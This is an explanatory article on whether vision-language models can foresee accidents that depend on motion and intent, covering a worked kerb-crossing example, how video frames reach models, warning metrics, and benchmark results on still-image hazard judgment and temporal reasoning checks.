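# Can vision-language models anticipate risk that depends on motion and intent?

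## Motion, intent and what a single frame leaves out

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images or video frames together with text and responds in text. Given a picture of a street, it can name the vehicles, read the signs and flag anything that looks dangerous. Researchers have begun to test whether VLMs can also warn of an accident before it happens. Most of the tests use dashcam footage, and the rest use footage from homes, sports grounds and building sites. Foreseeing an accident is a different ability from recognising a dangerous scene, because many accidents depend on how things move and what people intend to do, which a single frame shows only partly. Here, a snapshot judgment means an assessment of danger based on one frame, or on several frames without using their order.

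### A child at the kerb

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. A child is at the kerb 30 m ahead, 3 m to the side of the line the car's centre will follow. The car sweeps a path 2 m wide, so the near edge of the path is 2 m from the child and the far edge is 4 m. If nobody brakes, the car draws level with the child's starting point after 2.2 seconds.

A child who stands still is safe. A child who walks into the road at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, is in the car's path from 1.4 to 2.9 seconds, and the car arrives in the middle of that interval. A child who runs at 3 m/s is clear of the path by 1.3 seconds, almost a second before the car arrives.

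A single photograph taken at the start could show any of the three cases. It might show a bent knee or a lifted heel, but neither reveals how fast the child is moving, and anyone judging by appearance would probably think the running child was in the most danger. The photograph does not show the car's speed either. At 30 km/h, the car would take 3.6 seconds to cover the same 30 m, and the walking child would get across in time. Even time to collision, a common risk measure that divides the distance between two road users by their closing speed, starts at about 2.2 seconds in all three cases when measured along the road.

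A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from this speed needs 13.8 m to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate), so it must start braking by about 1.2 seconds. At that moment the walking child has not yet entered the car's path. If a human driver takes one second to respond, the warning must come by about 0.2 seconds, more than a second before the child is in the way. A warning half a second later leaves less than 7 m for braking, and the car reaches the child at about 35 km/h.

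By 0.2 seconds, a child who set off at the moment of the photograph has moved less than 25 cm. That is so little movement that a useful warning has to rely on other signs, such as the child leaning forward or looking at a friend on the far pavement instead of at the traffic. These are signs of intent, which is what a road user plans to do next, inferred from posture, gaze and surroundings as well as past movement. Movement helps more if the child had already been walking towards the road for a few seconds, though many children walk up to a kerb and stop there. Such a scene is a developing hazard, which is not yet an emergency but will become one unless somebody acts. Hazard perception tests for human drivers measure how soon a person responds to a developing hazard.

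### Layout, motion so far and intent

To warn about the child, a model may therefore need three things: the positions of the child, the kerb and the car's path; the motion of the child and the car so far; and some estimate of intent.

A still image can show most of a scene's layout, with distances estimated from size and perspective. Some of that layout may be lost, since many systems shrink images before processing them. *Vision and Language* (2026), a study of driving-scene safety, tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, as a general hazard detector. CLIP missed small hazards and classified the frames as normal driving, and the study suggested that shrinking the images may be why.

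A single frame can show some signs of intent, such as which way a child is facing, an adult holding the child's hand, or a ball in the road. It leaves out changes in behavior, such as the child turning to look at the car or slowing down, which observers often use to judge whether someone is about to cross.

A single frame leaves out almost all motion, apart from hints such as blur or a leg in mid-stride. It also leaves out changes in objects that may not be moving. The lights on an ambulance or a broken-down car may be flashing, but one frame shows them only as lit or unlit. *Vision and Language* gives this as a weakness of the standard CLIP set-up, which compares one image with one caption and so treats every frame in isolation. The paper proposes comparing the caption with a sequence of frames instead.

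A second frame is not enough on its own, because a camera in a car moves too. Suppose the camera is on the car's centre line, points straight ahead, and has a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide. At the start the child appears 96 pixels to one side of the middle. One second later the standing child has moved outwards to 179 pixels, and the running child has reached the middle of the image. The walking child is still at about 95 pixels and has only grown larger. Sailors likewise know that a ship is on a collision course if it comes closer while its bearing stays constant. A program that looked for sideways movement in the image would therefore miss the walking child, the only one the car is going to hit. To work out how things are moving in the street from how they move in the image, a model has to allow for the movement of its own camera.

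Some researchers design the task to separate evidence from inference. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) describes PR-Reasoner, a driving model that receives five frames from the car's own viewpoint. The frames end before the hazard comes into view and show only a precursor of it. The model must describe the scene, identify the precursor, state the risk that follows from it, and then suggest a response. The scene and the short history of motion are its evidence, but it must infer the hazard, and more footage from before the hazard appears would not remove that need.

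Scoring the parts separately also guards against a misleading total. *DRAMA-X* (2025), a driving benchmark (a standard set of test cases), gives separate scores for detecting road users, predicting their intent, assessing risk and suggesting an action. Models' intent scores rose and fell with their detection scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored below 1% on the combined measure of intent, which the researchers saw as a striking example of this dependence. They therefore reran the intent test with the road users' true positions supplied. A very low intent score may mean that a model misread a pedestrian's intent or that it never located the pedestrian.

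### How video reaches a model

Software selects a number of frames from a video, and only those frames enter the VLM. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of processing after that. First, a vision encoder divides each frame into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that describes it. Next, a projector, usually merging neighbouring patches, converts these lists into visual tokens, which have the format that the language model uses for words. Finally, the language model processes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the written question and produces an answer.

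The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their projector compresses each two-by-two square of patches into one token. The system puts a short text label before each group of frames, giving its time in the video in seconds, so the language model receives information about timing partly as text. To work out an object's speed, the model has to combine those labels with the object's change of position from one group of tokens to the next.

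How much the car in the example moves between frames depends on the sampling rate:

- at 1 frame a second, 13.9 m
- at 2 frames a second, 6.9 m
- at 30 frames a second, a common rate for ordinary video, 46 cm

Between frames, the walking child moves 1.4 m at 1 frame a second, 70 cm at 2 and just under 5 cm at 30. If a frame falls at the moment of the photograph, then at 1 or 2 frames a second it is the last one before the warning is due at 0.2 seconds. Earlier frames may show the child approaching the kerb, but no frame shows the first step into the road until it is too late for a human driver to stop. At 30 frames a second, about five more frames arrive before the warning is due.

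Low frame rates are nonetheless common. According to Google's documentation, its Gemini models sample video at 1 frame a second by default, which may lose detail in fast action, though users can set a higher rate. Some recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which parts of the video to inspect and adjusts the frame rate as it goes. The extra steps can delay the answer on short clips, and Google recommends the fixed mode where speed matters. Other models take a fixed number of frames regardless of the video's length. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) lists limits of 32 frames for LLaVA-OneVision, 20 for LLaVA-Vid and 8 for VideoLLaVA. Eight frames spread evenly over a 20-second clip are 2.5 seconds apart, so everything from the photograph to the collision could happen between two of them.

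Models sample few frames because processing every frame would take too many tokens. Gemini uses 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution, so one minute of video at 30 frames a second would take about 464,000 tokens at the higher figure. In the set-ups that *Beyond Heuristics* (2026) describes, LLaVA-OneVision uses 196 tokens for each of 32 frames, or 6,272 per clip, and LLaVA-Video uses 169 for each of 64 frames, or 10,816. Within a fixed token limit, representing each frame in more detail means including fewer frames.

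Several leading models do not accept video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as the only inputs. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for Claude allows at most 600 still images per request and says that only the first frame of an animation is used. A full high-definition frame uses 2,691 tokens on the newer Claude models, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would use about 81,000. Anyone testing these models on video therefore has to choose which frames to include, and the score depends on both the model and that choice.

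Some information about order can also disappear after sampling. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, examined 16 open models and found that eight of them, Qwen3-VL included, encode frames in pairs, with one set of tokens for every two frames. For frames *a* and *b*, the first step of the encoding comes to

½ *S*(*a* + *b*) + ½ *D*(*a* − *b*),

where *S* and *D* are filters that the model learned in training. The first term depends on the sum of the two frames and is the same whichever came first. Only the second term changes when the frames trade places, and in the eight models *D* was between 0.5% and 9.3% of the size of *S*. The tokens come close to a double exposure, with the child faintly in two places and little to show which place came earlier.

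Zhao and colleagues swapped the frames within each pair on two of the models, and accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Their test used general questions about videos with frames more than two seconds apart, so it does not measure the loss on a short clip of traffic. The tokens and time labels still preserve the order of the pairs after blending, so a child who crosses the road over ten frames appears in five successive positions. The loss matters most when only two or three frames cover the decisive movement.

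Tests designed for danger tend to sample video faster. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives models three-second windows of video at 10 frames a second, up to 31 frames at a time, with a short written summary of earlier events. At that rate, the car in the example moves 1.4 m between frames. In each dangerous video, human annotators marked the earliest frame at which visible evidence justifies a warning (the risk start) and the frame in which the accident begins. The median interval between the two in the 201 driving clips was 2.21 seconds, almost exactly the time the car needs to reach the child. Sampling once a second would put two or three frames in that interval, compared with about 22 in PaSBench-Video.

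As of December 2026, the strongest public models are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 series. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models from these families. Most published tests of risk anticipation used older models. Even in PaSBench-Video, from 2026, the newest models are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

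### Scoring warnings

A model that flags every case as dangerous will never miss a real danger, so any fair score has to include false alarms as well as the dangers caught. Recall is the share of truly dangerous cases that a model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it flags as dangerous. The table uses invented counts for 200 clips, 40 of them dangerous and 160 safe.

| | Model A | Model B | A model that always warns |
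|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous clips flagged (of 40) | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| Safe clips flagged (of 160) | 80 | 16 | 160 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 31% | 60% | 20% |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

F1, in the last row, combines recall with the share of alarms that were correct. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so it ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. Model A misses only four dangerous clips, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false, and its F1 is lower than Model B's.

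F1 depends on how many of the clips are dangerous, which is a weakness in almost any test of this kind. Suppose the set held 100 dangerous and 100 safe clips, and both models kept the same recall and false-alarm rate. Model A would now score 0.75 and Model B 0.71, reversing their order. The model that always warns would score 0.67. Researchers often use sets with about as many dangerous clips as safe ones, because film of accidents is scarce and a balanced set makes the most of it. Real driving consists overwhelmingly of safe moments, and there Model A's false alarms would be intolerable. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of clips, and recall and the false-alarm rate are more informative when reported together.

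The false-alarm rate depends on what counts as one case. In PaSBench-Video, a model decides every 0.3 seconds whether to warn, and a single warning anywhere in a safe clip makes the whole clip a false alarm. The median safe driving clip lasts 40 seconds, which gives a model about 130 chances to warn by mistake. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of producing a mistaken warning, the model would raise a false alarm in nearly three quarters of clips of that length. With only one question per clip and the same 1% chance of error, its false-alarm rate would be 1%.

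## How models judge danger from a single image

In *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*, Driessen, Dodou and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2023 to let it read images, to rate the danger in 210 photographs taken from the roof of a car in Germany. In an earlier study, 1,378 people had each rated 100 of these photographs from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk), so each photograph had about 650 ratings. The researchers compared the model's average rating of each photograph with the human average using the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

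A VLM rates danger the same way it generates any other text. It gives each possible next token a probability based on the image and the wording of the question, and the software builds the answer from the likely ones. Given one photograph per request, GPT-4V answered "20" on a scale of 0 to 100 in 73.7% of cases, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.38. It did much better with four photographs per request, which it could compare with one another.

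The correlation also depended on the wording of the prompt. The researchers tried 24 prompts, again with four photographs at a time. Asking how confident the driver would feel gave a correlation of −0.76, with more confidence indicating less risk, and asking about stress gave 0.73. Asking about traffic density gave 0.42, and asking about the risk to pedestrians gave only 0.13. Combining the answers to all 24 prompts into a single score gave 0.78. Adding the car's speed, as well as the number of people and the average size of objects found by detection software, raised the correlation to 0.83.

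Like GPT-4V, the human raters saw only still photographs and didn't know the car's speed, so a high correlation means that the model and the public agreed on how dangerous a street looks. People tended to give higher ratings to photographs taken at lower speeds (*r* = −0.63), probably because drivers slow down in busy streets. An open road looks safe in a photograph, even though faster driving makes any given crash worse.

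Much of that impression comes from things a still image does show. Large objects tend to be close, and their average size alone correlated with the human ratings at 0.54. A pedestrian's posture is also visible and can hint at intent. Some of the impression comes from familiar associations. People rated a photograph of a railway crossing as hazardous, for example, though the detection software could not recognise the crossing. *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025) reported similar agreement for a later model, GPT-4o, which came close to human judgments of visibility, traffic density and stop signs in 200 dashcam images. That result is preliminary, because only two people labelled the images and the researchers used them mainly to refine the prompts.

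### Naming the hazard and its timing

A model can agree with people about which streets look risky even if it cannot name the hazard or judge how soon it will matter. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested those two abilities on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh, where rickshaws, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians share the road with little lane discipline. Four students labelled each image with the main hazard, its severity, the right defensive actions and the timing of the risk (immediate, latent, both or none). A latent hazard is one that may emerge later, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a vehicle or a bus that blocks the view ahead.

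Of the 500 images, 404 were labeled latent, 41 immediate, and 55 as having no major hazard. The table gives the scores of three small open models. Its last column, calculated from the label counts, shows the score a program would get by always giving the same answer.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | One fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard correct | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% ("rickshaw") |
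| Risk timing correct | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% ("latent") |
| Severity correct | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% | – |
| High-severity scenes recognised (of 58) | 3 | 0 | 13 | – |

The models scored between 88.0% and 89.2% on the simplest question, whether the image contained a hazard. Answering "yes" every time would score 89.0%. Qwen2.5-VL named rickshaws as the main hazard in 426 images, about twice as many as the annotators did. The models often gave general advice, such as slowing down or preparing to brake, but they matched the full set of recommended actions in fewer than 2% of images.

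The timing scores call for some caution because the researchers did not measure how often independent annotators would agree. One student labelled each image and two reviewers checked it. A half-hidden pedestrian a few metres ahead could reasonably count as an immediate risk, and the answer may depend on the car's speed, which the image does not show. However, disagreement over what counts as immediate cannot explain all the errors. MiniCPM-V-4.6 reported a present danger in all 500 images, including the 55 without a major hazard, answering "both" for 283 and "immediate" for the other 217.

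The benchmark also labels two kinds of "trap". A hallucination trap is a scene that might lead a model to describe something that is not there. A Western-road-bias trap might lead it to assume zebra crossings, marked lanes or traffic signals where none exist. The annotators found hallucination traps in 324 images and bias traps in 285. The models had to flag these scenes themselves, and they caught at most 0.3% of the hallucination traps and 1.8% of the bias traps. These figures do not measure how often the models invented things, because a model could describe a scene correctly and still lose the point for not flagging the trap.

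### Moving one worker

Where a worker stands can determine whether an image of a construction site shows danger. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) built 355 pairs of images that differ in whether a worker is within reach of an excavator. For each pair, software removed all the workers from a real site photograph, then pasted one back close to the excavator in one image and well away from it in the other, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. Zhou screened the pairs by hand and rejected 420 of the first 500, mostly because the worker was too small to identify, then repaired many of the rejects by pasting the worker in at a larger size.

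The prompt required the answer HAZARD if the visible worker was inside the machine's operating zone, or close enough to it for a "struck-by" hazard, and SAFE otherwise. Qwen2.5-VL-7B labeled 84.5% of the near images HAZARD but only 25.9% of the far images SAFE. InternVL3.5-8B labeled all 710 images HAZARD.

Qwen2.5-VL was right on 55.2% of images and InternVL3.5 on 50%, close to what random guessing would give. Qwen2.5-VL usually gave the same answer to both images in a pair, even though the worker had moved. It answered HAZARD to both in 253 pairs and SAFE to both in 45, which together make up 84% of pairs. It got both images right in 47 pairs (13%), while random guessing would do so in about 25%.

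Ordinary test sets can hide this habit. Zhou also used 200 unedited photographs in four equal groups: a worker alone, an excavator alone, the two far apart, and the two close together. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 2%, 34%, 48% and 98% of the photographs in these groups as dangerous, for an accuracy of 78.5%. Many of the safe photographs lacked either a worker or an excavator, so a model could correctly call them safe without judging distance. On another 140 photographs, all containing both, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 65 of the 70 dangerous scenes and 62 of the 70 safe ones, for an accuracy of 52%. At those error rates, if 5% of scenes were dangerous, a flagged scene would have a 5.2% chance of being dangerous.

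Zhou traced the habit to the joint presence of a worker and an excavator. When the worker was missing from the edited scenes, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 11% of them. Adding a worker far from the machine raised that to 76%, and moving the worker close raised it only to 85%. Zhou describes a model's score for an image as

*S* = *b* + Δ*r* + ε,

where *S* is the logarithm of the odds of HAZARD over SAFE, *r* is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one, and ε is the variation between scenes. The model answers HAZARD when *S* is above zero. For Qwen2.5-VL, *b* was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, so the score for an average far image already favoured HAZARD by about two to one. For InternVL3.5, *b* was 8.03 and Δ only 1.03, on a nearly equivalent scale. Moving the worker away lowered its score, but never by enough to change the answer. InternVL3.5 flagged even the scenes with no worker in them.

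Nevertheless, both models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, contained information about the worker's position. Zhou trained a simple classifier on these activations and tested it on pairs it had not seen. The classifier correctly ranked a random near image against a random far one 82% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL and 91% for InternVL3.5, compared with 68% and 63% for the models' own scores. Zhou then used the classifier to lower Qwen2.5-VL's hazard score when the worker seemed far away. This raised the share of far images the model cleared from 36% to 58%, with the same recall on near images. The method changed none of InternVL3.5's answers. It is also far from ready for a real site, because the Qwen2.5-VL classifier fell to 52%, almost chance, on unedited photographs.

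Models can also miss hazards in images whose contents they identify correctly. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three models on 60 image pairs. The models correctly answered a question about what the images showed for 48 to 51 pairs, but correctly judged the safety of both images in only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it still correctly answered the question about what the image showed.

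Zhou's pairs vary position but don't show motion. A parked excavator and one whose boom is swinging towards the worker can look the same in a photograph, and a worker outside the machine's reach may be walking into range. A model could get a perfect score on this test without being able to anticipate either movement.

### Harmless scenes that look like emergencies

The same pattern appears outside building sites. For *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) made 100 pairs of AI-generated images, each matching an emergency with a harmless lookalike. In one pair, the first image shows a person who needs CPR and the second shows a class practising on a mannequin. They asked 17 VLMs whether each scene was dangerous or safe. Recall ranged from 70% to 100%, and the false-alarm rate from 31% to 96%.

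InternVL3-8B had the lowest false-alarm rate but missed 20 of the 100 emergencies. The study's results table implies false-alarm rates of about 54% for GPT-4o, 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4, though its text gives 38%, 39% and 42%. On 25 pairs of real photographs, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged every emergency and 19 of the safe scenes.

In at least 88% of the errors, the model had identified the objects correctly but exaggerated the risk. One answer warned that a child's shirt could be a choking hazard. All 17 models judged the same seven safe images to be dangerous, and misreading the picture caused a larger share of these errors. The models mistook a storm on a drive-in cinema screen for a real one, and ketchup for blood. People sometimes make this kind of mistake too. In October 2023, firefighters in New York and Seoul answered calls about fires that turned out to be fireplace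 videos on television.

Choi and colleagues told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk. The models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies. In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to decide separately whether a scene was hazardous and whether it was unusual. On Choi's images, models were significantly more accurate, on average, with a prompt that defined both terms than with the original two-way question. Models may therefore overreact partly because the original question gives them no way to report that a scene is odd but harmless.

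The problem remained. On the researchers' own images, GPT-4.1 caught 95% of hazards with that prompt, but only 69% of its alarms were right. Four worked examples raised the share of correct alarms to 80% but lowered the share of hazards caught to 90%. GPT-4.1 and two Gemini Flash models had the best F1 for hazards, 0.85. But worked examples did poorly on Choi's images, so the best prompt for one collection may not suit another.

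*SafetyALFRED* (2026), a test of safety in household tasks, found that nearly all the models tested reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. A model could make a similar mistake with the opening frame of a sports video, since a gymnast in mid-air looks much like somebody falling. Zhao and colleagues also recorded false alarms on safe video clips.

### Blur, darkness and hidden objects

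A verdict based on one frame also depends on the quality of that frame. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, studied this with CLIP, the caption-matching model that *Vision and Language* used as a hazard detector. Richards compared each image with hazardous captions, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and safe ones, such as "a normal highway scene". The hazard score was the best match among the hazardous captions minus the best match among the safe ones, and a positive score counted as a hazard.

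Richards then degraded 2,000 road images in seven ways, at five strengths each, and found that the verdict changed 14.4% of the time on average. Motion blur changed the most verdicts, 24.2%, mostly from hazard to non-hazard. Covering part of the image changed 17.8%, mostly from non-hazard to hazard. Reducing the resolution changed only 5.9%, but CLIP shrinks its input anyway, so this may have removed little detail that CLIP would have used.

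The images had no labels for true danger, so a changed verdict was not necessarily wrong. Still, motion blur more often hid a hazard from the models than revealed one, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to infer movement from a still image.

### What a still image is good for

Many hazards do not move. In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o looked for hazards in a virtual scene as part of a robot assistant. It found 18 of 19, including an unsecured gas cylinder and a blocked safety shower, but missed a cylinder hidden behind another object. It also raised four false alarms, two of them for things that were not there. Video would add little to this kind of search, except perhaps a view behind objects that hide a hazard.

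Drivers are also expected to act on still cues. According to *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, part of the UK's Highway Code, they should drive slowly past bus stops, where pedestrians may step out, and past parked ice cream vans, where children may run into the road. Some hazard perception tests for people use photographs for the same reason. In one described in *The Effects of Compensatory Scanning Training on Mobility*, people view each of 25 photographs for eight seconds and then choose whether to brake, release the accelerator or keep the same speed. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* cites evidence that drivers respond faster to hazards in pictures when they rate them as riskier.

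A cautious rating can also be correct when nobody knows how things are moving. Suppose that missing a danger costs *M*, a needless precaution costs *F*, and the probability of danger is *p*. Taking the precaution is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless precaution, the probability threshold for taking the precaution is 1%. Slowing down for a child at the kerb is therefore sensible even if nearly all such children stay where they are. Emergency braking requires a higher probability because a car behind may hit the one that stops. A model given only the photograph would have to assign the same *p* to all three children in the kerb example. It could justify slowing down for all three, but it could not identify the walking child as the one who requires emergency braking.

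## Whether video tests require watching the video

A video of the kerb would show which of the three children is standing, which is walking and which is running. But a model can answer a question about a video correctly without using the movement in it, because the wording of the question or a single frame may be enough to reveal the answer. To check for this, researchers compare the model's scores when it is given the question alone, with one frame, with the whole clip, and with the clip's frames shuffled or reversed. Most of these checks use videos of everyday activities, but the same shortcuts also appear in questions about driving.

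### The question without the video

In *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the questions from several popular benchmarks without the videos. It answered up to 50% correctly on two of them, Video-MME and NExT-QA. Video-MME has four options per question, so random guessing would get about 25%. In *TEMPCORE* (2025, revised 2026), Ok and Lee ran a similar check on eight open models with up to 8 billion parameters, replacing every frame with a plain grey image. Accuracy again reached 50% on some benchmarks. At least half of the models could guess the answers to 20% to 37% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

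Common sense explains some of this. One question in EgoTaskQA, a set of questions about video from body-worn cameras, is about the state of some juice before a person drinks it, and the answer is "In the cup". Memory may explain some of the rest. Ok and Lee compared Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, with Qwen3-VL-8B, which adds training on images and video. With no usable picture, the second model scored 13.3 points higher on LongVideoBench and 8.7 points higher on Video-MME. The questions may have been in its training data, or the added training may have made it better at multiple-choice tests, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

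If a model scores no better than chance on the text alone, answering the questions probably requires visual input, though a still image may be enough. A high text-only score makes a correct answer poor evidence that the model used the video, although it may still use the video when it has one.

### One frame or many

Plizzari, Tonioni and colleagues (2025), in *Omnia de EgoTempo*, compared three sets of questions about first-person video, including their own, EgoTempo, which has 500 open-ended questions on clips averaging 45 seconds. The table shows the accuracy of Google's Gemini Flash with the text only, with the middle frame, and with one frame per second of video.

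| | Text only | One frame | One frame a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoTaskQA | 57.8% | 40.6% | 54.9% |
| EgoSchema | 31.3% | 50.6% | 70.5% |
| EgoTempo | 10.0% | 9.2% | 39.1% |

On EgoTaskQA, the model scored no higher with the video than with the text alone, and it scored lower with a single frame. For example, when asked whether opening something had changed the state of a fridge, it often said no because the fridge was not in the frame. On EgoSchema, one frame accounted for most of the final score. EgoTempo was the only benchmark where one frame added nothing to the text but the full clip raised accuracy about fourfold.

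That result partly reflects how EgoTempo was made. Plizzari and colleagues discarded the questions that Gemini could answer from a single frame, so a Gemini model was bound to do badly when given only one frame. Another model might do better. EgoSchema is also multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses more likely than on EgoTempo's open-ended questions.

Even where extra frames help, the model may not be using movement, because more frames are also more likely to show the information needed to answer. One EgoTempo question asks where a yellow towel is at the beginning of the video. A single frame from the beginning would be enough to answer it, but the middle frame probably wouldn't be. Another asks how many cutting boards appear, which may take several frames but does not depend on their order.

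Ok and Lee tested how much the choice of frames matters. They used software to rate how well each frame matched the question and its correct answer. Each model then received either 32 of the best-matching frames or 32 of the worst, with both selections spread over the clip. The best frames raised accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on long-video benchmarks but only 3.5 points on short-video ones (three minutes or less). Depending on the benchmark, 5.5% to 31% of the questions both needed a picture and were sensitive to which frames the models saw.

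The other questions may still require a sense of time. Ok and Lee scored frames at 10 per second, so a four-second clip of the child at the kerb would have 40. The best 32 and the worst 32 would have 24 frames in common, and both selections would show the whole walk into the road. A question about the child's speed would look insensitive to frame choice even though no single frame could answer it. In a small check, a human rater judged that 23 of 48 questions the method had classed as insensitive did need information about time. Ok and Lee do not claim that their selected questions measure reasoning about time.

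### Shuffled frames

Shuffling a video's frames changes only their order, so if a model's accuracy stays the same, it did not need the order to answer. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same on several benchmarks after shuffling. Shuffling slightly raised Gemini's score on EgoSchema and GPT-4o's on NExT-QA.

They then used the two models to sort the questions in seven benchmarks:

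- If both models answered correctly without the video, the question counted as answerable from text.
- If both answered correctly with the frames in order and again after each of two shuffles, it counted as "semantic", meaning that the content of the frames was enough.
- If either model was right with the frames in order but wrong once they were shuffled, it counted as "temporal".
- Everything else went into a fourth group, "others".

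The share of temporal questions ranged from about 9% in NExT-QA and EgoSchema to 23% in LVBench, a set of very long videos. It was 14% in Video-MME.

These shares depend on the two models as well as the questions. A model that answers inconsistently will sometimes be right before a shuffle and wrong after it by chance, which inflates the temporal group. Questions that depend on order but that neither model can answer are counted among the "others", which made up 19% to 47% of each benchmark. With a stronger model, many of those might move into the temporal group.

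The groups can also be small. EgoSchema, for example, has only 45 temporal questions. Qwen2-VL-7B beat LLaVA-Video-7B on EgoSchema overall, 65.8% to 61.8%, but lost on the temporal questions, 37.8% to 46.7%. Feng and colleagues took this as a sign of a weaker grasp of time, but the gap is only four questions, 17 correct answers against 21.

Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, applied all the checks to seven small open models from three families (Qwen3-VL, Molmo2 and PerceptionLM). One of the two benchmarks was TempCompass, which has 1,580 multiple-choice questions of five types on 410 short videos, some of which its makers had reversed. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter Molmo2's accuracy on each type, always scored against the answer for the unaltered clip.

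| Question about | Blank frames | One frame | Full video | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What action takes place | 49.7% | 90.8% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| How something changes | 38.9% | 36.8% | 81.9% | 42.6% | 15.3% |
| Order of events | 38.7% | 48.0% | 77.5% | 44.3% | 14.9% |
| Direction of movement | 37.6% | 34.9% | 55.2% | 39.1% | 33.7% |
| Speed | 40.4% | 43.2% | 53.3% | 46.9% | 53.9% |
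| All questions | 41.2% | 51.4% | 72.8% | 54.5% | 44.2% |

Averaged over each model family, the full video added a little over 20 points to the single-frame score for both Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL. Showing the frames in the correct order added 37 points on questions about change and at least 30 on the order of events, but only 12 to 14 on direction. It added 5 points for Molmo2 and 1 for Qwen3-VL on speed, and about 1 for both on actions. A good overall score on TempCompass may therefore be strong evidence that a model can recognise actions but weak evidence that it can follow movement.

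Speed has to be worked out from changes of position between frames, and shuffling scrambles those changes. A model that loses almost no accuracy when the frames are shuffled may therefore never have been measuring speed this way, though Rahman describes speed as a question that needs several frames but not their order. Molmo2 scored only 53.3% on the full video, so its accuracy had little room to fall. In a related test on Qwen3-VL, Rahman changed the spacing of the codes that mark each frame's position, from a quarter of the normal gap to eight times the normal gap. Accuracy on speed stayed between 46% and 51%.

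Shuffling a video's frames can't show why a model's score stays the same. The question may not depend on frame order, or the model may be unable to use it.

### Reversed frames

Reversing the video is a stronger test because it often changes the right answer in a predictable way. For example, a clip of a door opening shows a door closing when played backwards. A model should change its answer if it follows the sequence, but not if it relies on how the scene looks.

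In the table, playing the clips backwards cut accuracy on change and on the order of events to about 15%, well below the score with blank frames. Molmo2 was mostly describing the reversed event rather than guessing at random, and those descriptions were marked wrong against the original answer. Accuracy on speed and actions hardly changed, as expected, because a reversed clip runs at the same speed and usually shows a recognisable version of the same action.

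Models tend to answer as if events run forwards. TempCompass includes reversed clips, with the correct answers changed to match, and all seven models scored 19 to 33 points lower on these than on the originals. For six of the models, 59% to 75% of the errors matched the correct answer for the forward version, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random. When a time-lapse of construction was reversed so that it looked like a demolition, models answered that the structure was going up. A low score on reversed video can therefore reflect an expectation about how events usually unfold as much as a failure to detect movement.

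### When the pixels and the position codes disagree

A model can infer the order of frames from several cues. The frames arrive in sequence, many systems add a written time label to each, and the software attaches a code to every visual token marking its position. These cues normally agree, so researchers cannot tell from a correct answer which one the model used.

Rahman fed in the frames backwards but kept each frame's position code from the original clip, so the pixels ran backwards while the codes ran forwards. Rahman then scored every answer against both the forward event and the backward one, because a fall in accuracy alone might only mean that the strange input had confused the model.

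The clearest results came from TVBench, the second benchmark, whose questions are designed to be hard to answer from a single frame or from shuffled frames. The table covers 232 four-option questions about which way something moves. The first results column is for an ordinary backwards video, in which the codes match the reversed frames.

| | Backward answer, codes matching | Backward answer, codes in conflict | Forward answer, codes in conflict |
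|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

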